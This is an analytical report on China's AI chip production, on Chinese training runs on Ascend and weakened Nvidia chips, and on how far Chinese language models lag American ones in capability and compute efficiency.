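Others also think China's position is stronger than the chip specifications suggest. In 2025, Jensen Huang said that China was "right behind us". Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research argues that export controls are pushing China to build an alternative set of chips and software. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, a November 2026 report in the state-media outlet Global Times, quotes the Chinese analyst Xiang Ligang, who says the gap in chipmaking is "no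 longer wide" and points to Chinese-made lithography equipment. But the machine in the article uses "dry" lithography, and 7 nm production needs the more advanced immersion type.

The best argument for this view relies on Huawei's large systems, and Epoch AI thinks their software could improve quickly as Chinese developers find and report problems. But Huawei groups the chips in its new 8,192-chip SuperPod into racks of 64 and blocks of 1,024, and data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested.

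Good system design gets more work out of each chip, but the number of chips still limits Huawei's total computing power. If its systems somehow achieved twice the utilisation of Nvidia's, Huawei's 2026 chips would do about 8% as much useful work as Nvidia's instead of 4%. If Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 950DTs is right, they would fill only 39 of the new SuperPods.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* reports that the first phone chip to use it has 53.5% more transistors in the same area. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run hotter. At the defect rate in the example above, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. If Huawei bonded them without testing them first, both layers would work in fewer than 2% of stacks.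 Epoch AI expects the first stacked Ascend in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip.

Huawei's own statements suggest that production volume is the problem. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Xu believes Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but also that the company lacks the capacity to meet Chinese demand. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expects a surplus of computing power eventually, according to Caixin Global (2025). But SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, says the industry expects a severe shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028.

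### Paying more does not quickly produce more chips

A rich company or government can pay the extra cost of training on Ascend chips, but these chips are scarce, so a developer that offers more for them mostly takes them from another Chinese buyer.

China can increase supply by subsidising low yields and building more factories, but this takes time. CXMT's new Shanghai memory plant will not reach volume production until 2027. Even in existing factories, an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, according to a JP Morgan estimate that Tom's Hardware cites. Similar chips take about three months at TSMC.

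The shortage could be much less severe by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China processes 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents a year. That would still be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Before then, the effect of the shortage depends on the size of the training run. A run as large as Grok 4's would need 220,000 910Cs, about half of the number Huawei will make in 2026, so it would be possible if the government or a very large company gathered that many in one place.

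A frontier run in mid-2028 would be far harder. At the slowest growth rate considered earlier, it would need 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 2 million H100 equivalents running for nine months at 30% utilisation. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about half that many in all of 2028. Chips from earlier years would help, but their owners would have to stop using them for other work. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise Huawei's 2028 output to 11 million H100 equivalents. That would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

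## Models trained on older or Chinese chips

In June 2026 the Chinese food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and said it had trained the model on 50,000 Chinese chips. By the standard rule, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times DeepSeek-V3's total and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about the same amount of compute a year earlier, and there seems to be no public record of a much larger run on Chinese chips.

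The table lists the main models that developers say they trained on weakened Nvidia chips or on Chinese ones. It also includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose training hardware is disputed. "Training" covers both pre-training and post-training.

| Model | Date | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Chips | Work done on them | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark 3.5 (iFlytek) | January 2024 | – | About 10,000 Ascends | Training | iFlytek |
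| Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | November 2024 | 389 / 52 | Nvidia H20s | Training | Tencent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 / 37 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | Training | DeepSeek |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | April 2025 | 135 / 135 | 8,192 Ascends | Training | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | May 2025 | 718 / 39 | About 6,000 Ascends | Training | Huawei |
| TeleChat3, 105B version (China Telecom) | December 2025 | 105 / 4.7 | Ascend 910Bs | Training | China Telecom |
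| TeleChat3, largest version | December 2025 | 1,119 / over 26 | 8,192 Ascends | Training | China Telecom and Huawei |
| GLM-Image (Zhipu) | January 2026 | 16 / 16 | Ascends | Training | Zhipu |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1,600 / 49 | Nvidia Blackwells; Chinese chips | Training (disputed); serving | Unemployment Labs; press reports |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | 1,600 / 48 | 50,000 Chinese chips | Training and serving | Meituan |
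| Xing4.1-Preview (China Telecom) | November 2026 | 285 / 17 | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training at least | China Telecom |

Where there is a token count, the standard rule gives the training compute:

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 13.2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 35 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |
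| Hunyuan-Large | 7 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| TeleChat3, 105B version | 15 | 4.2 × 10²³ | 0.1% |

Almost all of this information comes from the developers themselves. But several companies have now described large pre-training runs on Chinese chips, some in considerable technical detail, and there is little reason to doubt that such runs work.

Meituan's training run for LongCat-2.0 fell short of frontier scale. It used 10²⁵ FLOP, only half of the (very uncertain) estimate for GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. The model's information page, *LongCat-2.0*, nevertheless describes the run as proof that the company can do "frontier-scale training" on alternative hardware.

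### Weakened Nvidia chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented training run on weakened chips, but it was a fairly easy test because the H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is a harder test. Gupta and colleagues found the H20 listed as its training chip in Tencent's published notes, and the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

Tencent's training scripts use Nvidia's communication library, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100's generation, and a way of passing data directly between chips that Nvidia restricts to its data center products. Together, these rule out AMD's chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. The scripts don't show whether Tencent used H20s, A100s or H100s, so the claim that it used the legal chip, the H20, depends on Tencent's word. Tencent had openly used A100s for an earlier image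 model.

Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for arithmetic speed. At 15% of the H100's speed and 35% utilisation, training Hunyuan-Large would have taken about 5,000 H20s running for 100 days. About 750 H800s could have done it in the same time. If Tencent's account is right, a rich company could make up for very slow chips at this scale by using about seven times as many.

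### Early runs on Chinese chips

iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition, was among the first to claim a large language model trained on Chinese chips. It said in January 2024 that it had trained Spark 3.5 on a cluster of about 10,000 Ascends, which it had built with Huawei. Without parameter and token counts, there is no way to estimate how much computation the model took, or how much of the cluster worked on it.

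Huawei's Pangu Ultra has less than a tenth of LongCat-2.0's parameters and was trained on less than half as much text, but it took slightly more compute because it is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far to complete its training on Chinese-made chips. It is the largest by parameters, but apparently not by compute.

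Huawei had an interest in a good result, and its engineers knew the chips better than any customer did. In July 2025, anonymous researchers accused Huawei of building a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, on parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it. The accusation matters because a developer that starts from another company's trained parameters skips most of the training, which may have been done on Nvidia chips.

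China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, was the next to attempt a large run. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) takes the TeleChat3 models as a sign that Chinese chips might support frontier-scale development. The flagship it describes is weak evidence for that. Only 4.7 billion of its 105 billion parameters are active, so training it took about 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. A less prominent dense version with 36 billion parameters would have taken nearly eight times as much compute as the flagship, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, if it was also trained on 15 trillion tokens.

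The largest TeleChat3 model is a better test. Liu and colleagues report that China Telecom trained it on 8,192 Ascend devices, and they give its dimensions. Those dimensions imply that each token passes through experts with about 26 billion parameters in total, and attention layers with several billion more. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take at least 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Zhipu's GLM-Image shows that Ascends can also train an image generator. With 16 billion parameters, it says little about training at scale.

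### LongCat-2.0

The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan's LongCat team dates from 2023 and released its first model only in late 2025. If a food delivery company with such a young team could train a model of this size on Chinese chips, the skills to do so are not confined to Huawei and its closest partners.

Meituan hasn't named the chip, however. The model's page refers only to "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work). The launch statement gave the number of chips but not the maker. GMT8 Press had reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that Meituan used between 50,000 and 60,000 chips.

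The software gives the best clue to who made the chips. According to Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, Meituan said it used the Huawei Collective Communication Library, which moves data between Huawei's chips. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, explains that outsiders settled on the Ascend 910C because of details such as the network speed and the 64 gigabytes of memory per processor. An analyst cited in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* points to Huawei's Atlas 950 system instead. But Huawei planned that system for late 2026, and a preview of LongCat-2.0 was out by April, so the 910C seems more likely.

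Meituan may have legal reasons for its silence. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules.

Meituan also claimed to have China's first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. China Telecom's largest TeleChat3 model has 1.1 trillion parameters and is about six months older, so Meituan seems to be first only in the size of the cluster it used.

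杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, lists the measures Meituan says it took to keep such a large cluster working. Its engineers made the system recover from failures automatically and continue with more or fewer chips as machines broke down or came back. They also improved how it handled communication errors. Meituan says these changes together reduced the daily failure rate by more than 70%.

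A faulty chip is harder to detect when it returns wrong numbers without crashing. Ordinary parallel arithmetic can give slightly different results on each run, because the order of additions varies and affects the rounding, so a small error is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Meituan rewrote important operations to give identical results on every run, then compared the outputs bit by bit. The company says pre-training had no unrecoverable jumps in prediction error, and its engineers never had to go back to an earlier version of the model.

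Parts of LongCat-2.0's design also suit the hardware. Its sparse attention selects some of the earlier tokens in continuous blocks, so the chip can read them in sequence instead of fetching them from scattered places in memory. When the model serves users, adjacent layers share a selection. The model also contains experts that pass a token on unchanged. Easy tokens go to more of these experts, so the number of active parameters varies from 33 billion to 56 billion, with an average of 48 billion.

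Meituan's numbers are roughly consistent. It reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day. At that speed, 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. It also says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". Two million, the least that phrase could mean, would take 50,000 chips 40 days.

These figures also imply low output per chip. A trillion tokens a day requires about 67 trillion useful FLOP/s from each chip, half of what Sun and colleagues measured on the 910C in their large test. Meituan may be counting each of the 910C's two processors as an accelerator. The cluster would then have had 25,000 910Cs, each performing almost exactly as well as in that test. Long documents would also have added attention calculations that the standard rule leaves out.

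At a trillion tokens a day, the cluster would need almost five years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training. Meituan could in principle buy more chips, since 25,000 to 50,000 910Cs would be only 3–6% of Huawei's estimated output for 2025. But finishing in 100 days at the same speed per chip would require a cluster more than 17 times as big, and nobody has shown that so many Ascends work well together.

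Nobody outside Meituan knows what the run cost, but the company's figures allow a rough estimate. Two million accelerator-days is 48 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's H800s would have needed about 8 million chip-hours for the same computation, which would cost around $16 million to rent. If Meituan used 50,000 910Cs bought at the list price and they last four years, the run used up $36 million worth of chips, or half that if Meituan counted each 910C's two processors separately. Servers and networks would roughly double either chip figure.

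LongCat-2.0 may therefore have cost two to four times as much to train on Ascends as it would have on H800s. This estimate compares an owner's costs with a rental price. It also takes "millions" to mean two million, which could easily be too low.

### Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is smaller than LongCat-2.0, but its developers have explained much more about how they trained it. *TeleChat to Xing4* gives the type and number of chips and the software used, and describes how the engineers designed the 285-billion-parameter model around the 910C's strengths and weaknesses.

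The engineers chose fewer, wider layers because each extra layer adds work that the 910C does slowly, such as rescaling results and choosing experts. They made each expert a third wider and sent every token to eight experts instead of six, so that large multiplications make up more of the computation. The published comparison of the two designs covers speed. The engineers say the wider model is just as good, but they give no test results to support that.

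The second decision was to speed up Xing4.1-Preview on long texts with a sparse attention method from DeepSeek, in which a small component called an indexer picks the earlier tokens that matter for each new one. Several layers share the indexer's choice, so the chip doesn't repeat the search in every layer. In simulations using Huawei's software, with texts of 256,000 tokens, sparse attention made the model process prompts 2.7 times as fast as ordinary attention, and sharing the choices raised that to 4.7 times. The engineers warn that real systems may gain less.

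Other changes made training itself faster. After the engineers removed the pipeline, each step took 31.8 seconds on the 1,024-processor test cluster. The training method, Muon, needs a complete table of parameters to calculate each correction, but each processor stores only a slice. In the simple version, all the processors that share a table assemble it and repeat the same calculation. The engineers instead gave each table to a single processor, which sends the results to the others. This cut the step to 28.9 seconds.

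The engineers then tested two further changes separately, each against the 28.9-second version. The first was to keep some of the intermediate results that training discards and recalculates, choosing those that saved the most time for the memory they used. One operation, for example, took 38 milliseconds to repeat in each layer, but its result occupied only 193 megabytes. Keeping the chosen results reduced the step to 26.9 seconds. The second change was to calculate the indexer's corrections earlier, so that the data behind them could be deleted sooner. This reduced the step to 24.5 seconds. The combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the two.

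The technical report does not give a token count. Training the model would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion tokens, the figure for TeleChat3, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ with 35 trillion, the figure for LongCat-2.0. The run was probably not much larger than DeepSeek-V3's, and may have been less than half its size.

Judging from the test results, in which each step covered 4.2 million tokens, the run might have taken roughly two to four months for 15 trillion tokens. The range reflects uncertainty about whether the test counted cards or individual processors. The estimate assumes that the full cluster of 8,192 cards matched the fastest test's speed per chip, with no failures and very long texts throughout. Developers usually train on shorter texts for most of a run, which is faster.

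It is somewhat unclear whether the model was also post-trained on Ascends. VietTimes reports China Telecom's claim that it trained the model entirely on Ascends, but the technical report names only the chips used for pre-training the 285-billion-parameter version, not those used for post-training. It says that a smaller, 29-billion-parameter model in the series was trained only on Ascends.

China Telecom is now training a trillion-parameter model in the same series. Its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, says it operates six Chinese-made clusters of around 10,000 chips each, which would give it the hardware for larger runs (IT之家, *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设*, 2026). Ke says the company has always followed the principle of training Chinese models on Chinese chips. A state-owned company may follow such a principle even when Nvidia chips would be cheaper, so its choice is not evidence that Ascends are good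 value.

### DeepSeek, from R2 to V4

DeepSeek's experience with Ascends was much worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after its R1 reasoning model became famous that January. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascends, but ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving. The failure reportedly contributed to a delay in R2's release.

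This is the strongest evidence against the Ascend, because DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in China and had help from the manufacturer. But Huawei was training its own Pangu models on thousands of Ascends at about the same time, so the chips could do such work. DeepSeek may have struggled partly because it relied on methods it had developed for Nvidia hardware, such as V3's 8-bit arithmetic and custom communication code. A company that designs a model for Ascends from the start, as China Telecom did, avoids some of these problems.

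DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. It is about the same size as LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. If DeepSeek trained it on a similar amount of text, the training also took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Accounts of V4-Pro's hardware differ mainly because people mix up pre-training, post-training and serving. Shen reports that DeepSeek used Chinese chips for V4-Pro only to serve users. The Blackwell pattern that Unemployment Labs found is good evidence that DeepSeek at least began training the model on Nvidia's advanced chips, though it could have switched to Ascends later.

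*SLAI T-Rex* describes how the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute later used Ascend chips to post-train DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro model for operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport. The model's average score on four tests in that field rose from 70% to 77%. The main training set for this specialisation contained only about 10,000 high-quality examples.

This kind of work shows that Ascends can hold and adjust a very large model. It is much less demanding than pre-training, which starts from random numbers and has to remain stable through trillions of tokens, and it costs less to repeat. The Shenzhen project therefore doesn't prove that V4 was "trained on Huawei chips", since V4's pre-training probably took place on Blackwells.

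### Most leading models still depend on Nvidia

Chinese developers used Western chips for more than 90% of the notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Nearly all the Ascend runs described above came after that period, but reliance on Western chips had not disappeared by late 2026. Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Unemployment Labs found Nvidia patterns in recent models from nine Chinese developers, including the Hopper pattern in Alibaba's.

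This doesn't show that Ascends can't produce a leading model. Companies that already had Nvidia chips, or could rent them, had little reason to spend months moving their software. The successful Ascend runs also come disproportionately from companies with special reasons to use Chinese hardware, such as Huawei itself and a state-owned operator. Meituan is the main exception, and it has not explained its choice of chip.

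Alibaba's next generation of models may soon be a more useful test. In November 2026 the company said it was using chips from T-Head, its own semiconductor unit, to train them, according to VietTimes, which retells a report from the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post. Alibaba expects to pre-train and post-train most of its future models entirely on Chinese chips.

Alibaba, which also sells chips, has so far only stated its intent. It has not named a model or said how many chips or how much compute it would use. The plan is still a notable change for one of China's leading developers. T-Head would become a second Chinese supplier of chips for large training runs, although it would compete with Huawei for scarce memory. If Alibaba publishes the new models' parameters, outsiders may be able to check whether they still show the Hopper pattern.

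## How far Chinese models lag and how efficiency narrows the gap

The best Chinese models of 2026 were about four to eight months behind the best American ones on most broad tests. This gap is shorter than expected. Chinese developers had roughly a tenth as much compute, which would put them one to two years behind by common estimates of how fast training methods improve.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed is a fair proxy for the gap between the countries.

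Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does a similar calculation with the Artificial Analysis index. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a later measurement of the same skills.

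| Evaluator | Models | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
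| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Benchmarks in several fields | about 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

Epoch AI takes each day's best open model and calculates how long ago the best closed model was no better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random samples of the data, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months instead of four. The comparison of countries instead treats scores within one point as equal. The longest lag in that comparison, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

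CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the model's capability and the problem's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

It then finds the values that best fit the results, weighting the five fields equally. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the problems that V4-Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

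AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks, which takes a long series of correct steps. On that test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks.

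### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how evaluators measure the lag. Suppose a Chinese model released in April 2026 is exactly as good as GPT-5. The lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. But on Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5 stayed at or near the top until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The Chinese model would have been level with the frontier until then, so the lag is only five months if counted from November. Epoch AI counts from the date a better model appeared. CAISI counted from the release of the matching model when it described V4-Pro as similar to GPT-5, but it also fitted trend lines to the two countries' best models and again found a gap of about eight months.

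The choice of benchmarks matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about two months behind. CAISI got a much worse result with tests missing from DeepSeek's report, two of which use problems that are not public:

| Benchmark | Problems | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Public science questions | 90% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public mathematics problems | 96% | 96% |
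| PortBench | Private programming tasks | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |

Public problems can leak into training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Some public tests are also too easy to distinguish the best models. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to make sure it was running the model properly.

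*How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Applying that correction to Epoch AI's four-month figure would give about eight months, the same as CAISI's figure. The correction may be too large, because private testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

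Chinese developers do not appear to inflate individual scores more than others do. The research programme SPAR (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent results. Self-reported scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. DeepSeek's favourable comparison therefore probably reflects its choice of benchmarks more than exaggerated results.

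Unreleased models also bias the measured lag. If an American developer finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese developer releases its own immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Chinese developers also hold models back for testing, so the bias is the difference between the two delays, which nobody outside the companies knows.

How far Kimi K3 lags American models depends heavily on the task. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented this as a reset of the AI race. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best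 American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 flaws from the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best American models managed it for an average of 20 flaws.

The Artificial Analysis index gives the gap in points, which are hard to convert into months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading American model scored 60, but an American model had reached 51 less than four months earlier. By late 2026, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and the leading American model 65. The gap had doubled from 9 to 18 points, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so this is weak evidence that Chinese models were falling behind.

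The other measurements show no clear trend either. Epoch AI's lag for open models averaged three months up to October 2025, then rose slightly to four months in 2026. AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the top of AISI's newer range.

A constant lag can have different consequences as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a model six months behind a very useful one may also be very useful.

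### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is what allows a follower with less compute to catch up at all. Researchers disagree about how fast it improves:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | about 3-fold |
| Epoch AI (2025) | about 6-fold |
| A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | 16- to 60-fold, for catching up |

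Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what they measured. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, so they missed most of the gains from post-training. Epoch AI's later figure uses benchmark scores, which include those gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a level falls once somebody else has reached it. A developer catching up can copy known methods and learn from the leader's models, so the compute it needs should fall faster. This estimate is the most relevant to Chinese developers, but it is also the most sensitive to benchmark tuning, because a small model that does well only on public tests makes progress look faster than it is.

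Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to account for an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the main innovations of the period together produced less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so small runs benefit from it far less than large ones.

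This puts developers with little compute at a disadvantage, because an innovation that saves the leader a lot of compute may save them much less. They may also miss the innovation, since small-scale tests may not show that it works. The effect on the leading Chinese developers is probably limited for now, because they already use transformers and their training runs of 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP are far larger than the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

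### From efficiency to a lag in months

A simple formula converts a difference in compute into a delay. If the compute needed for a given level falls by the same factor every year, a follower can reach the leader's old level once the accumulated fall equals the ratio between their training runs:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

With a tenth of the compute, the lag is 2.1 years if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, 1.3 years if by a factor of 6, and 0.6 years if by a factor of 60.

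The ratio in this formula compares the leader's original run with the follower's later one. But a follower's compute usually grows while it is catching up. If the ratio is tenfold at the time of the leader's run, the lag is shorter, and the follower's yearly growth in compute has to go into the formula too:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain × yearly growth in the follower's compute)

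The table below gives the lag in months. The second and third columns are calculated assuming that the follower's compute grows 2.9-fold a year, as it did for the largest Chinese models until January 2025.

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10× less compute, no growth | 10× less, with growth | 50× less, with growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 13 | 22 |
| 6× | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| 16× | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| 60× | 7 | 5 | 9 |

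With growth included, the two catch-up rates give lags of five and seven months, well within the measured range. The slower rates still give lags above that range. This somewhat supports the idea that catching up is faster than ordinary progress, but the formula is crude. It assumes that everyone uses compute equally well, that efficiency improves steadily, and that a model's quality depends only on its training run.

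The last column gives a rough guide to when a Chinese developer could match GPT-6 Astra. Astra may have used about 50 times as much compute as Kimi K3, based on the earlier estimate for Astra and the 3,000 Blackwell chips that Unemployment Labs thinks Kimi K3 needed. If that is right and Chinese compute keeps growing at the old rate, a Chinese developer would match Astra between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A match in early 2027 would suggest that compute matters less than the formula assumes.

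### Why Chinese models are closer than expected

Comparisons between individual models suggest even faster catch-up than the estimates above. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and gives it a capability score of 150.0. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2, a difference within the margin of error. An elevenfold reduction in training compute over that time is equivalent to about 170-fold a year.

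Training methods are not thought to improve that fast. The figure for GPT-5's compute is a speculative estimate, and if OpenAI used a third as much, the implied rate of improvement falls to 17-fold a year. Public benchmarks may also overstate Kimi K2.5's abilities. Still, comparing the two models suggests that better methods are not the whole explanation.

Another reason is that the best American models have not used as much compute as their developers could have. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. If efficiency improves 6 times a year and compute does not grow, a follower with Kimi K2.5's compute would need 2.5 years to match a training run of Grok 4's size, but 1.4 years to match one of GPT-5's size. Followers' advantage will shrink if American developers return to very large runs, as OpenAI says it did with Astra.

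Smuggled or rented chips would not change Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for most Chinese models, because Epoch calculates them from each model's published size and the amount of text it was trained on. Hidden chips could still help in ways these estimates miss, for example by allowing more experiments before the final training run.

Copying published or leaked ideas helps developers catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, built one nearly as good within seven months, probably with about half the compute. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. But Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute, because a follower still has to find out what works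 and then complete a training run of perhaps three months. Leading developers also borrow ideas from followers, especially those that publish their models.

Chinese researchers probably don't have more ideas, either. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, which gives the richer ones an advantage. Richer companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI says junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

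Chinese developers seem to use their compute at least as well as American developers with similar amounts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, updated a few weeks earlier, took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and gpt-oss-120b has only about half as many parameters, so this doesn't prove that Alibaba's methods were better.

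### Three ways to save compute

Mixture of experts saves less compute than the earlier 18-fold comparison for DeepSeek-V3 suggests, because a version with all its parameters active would have performed better. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a more useful comparison. This dense model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, over 11 times V3's total, yet V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. V3 came out five months later and benefited from newer methods and data, so mixture of experts accounts for only part of the difference. The design doesn't save memory, because the chips must still store every parameter.

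Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves time rather than FLOP, and the numbers use less memory and network bandwidth. Rounding errors can build up, so DeepSeek used 8 bits for the large multiplications and kept more sensitive steps at higher precision. In its tests, this mix changed the prediction error by less than 0.25%. Developers with A100s or Ascend 910Cs, which lack native support for the format, can't get the same benefit.

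Sparse attention reduces the computation needed for long texts. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, compares each token with at most 2,048 others. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the average token has 64,000 before it, so the number of full comparisons falls by a factor of about 30. The component that chooses the 2,048 still scans every earlier token, but this takes little computation. Most pre-training uses shorter texts, so sparse attention mainly saves computation in serving users and in reinforcement learning with long answers.

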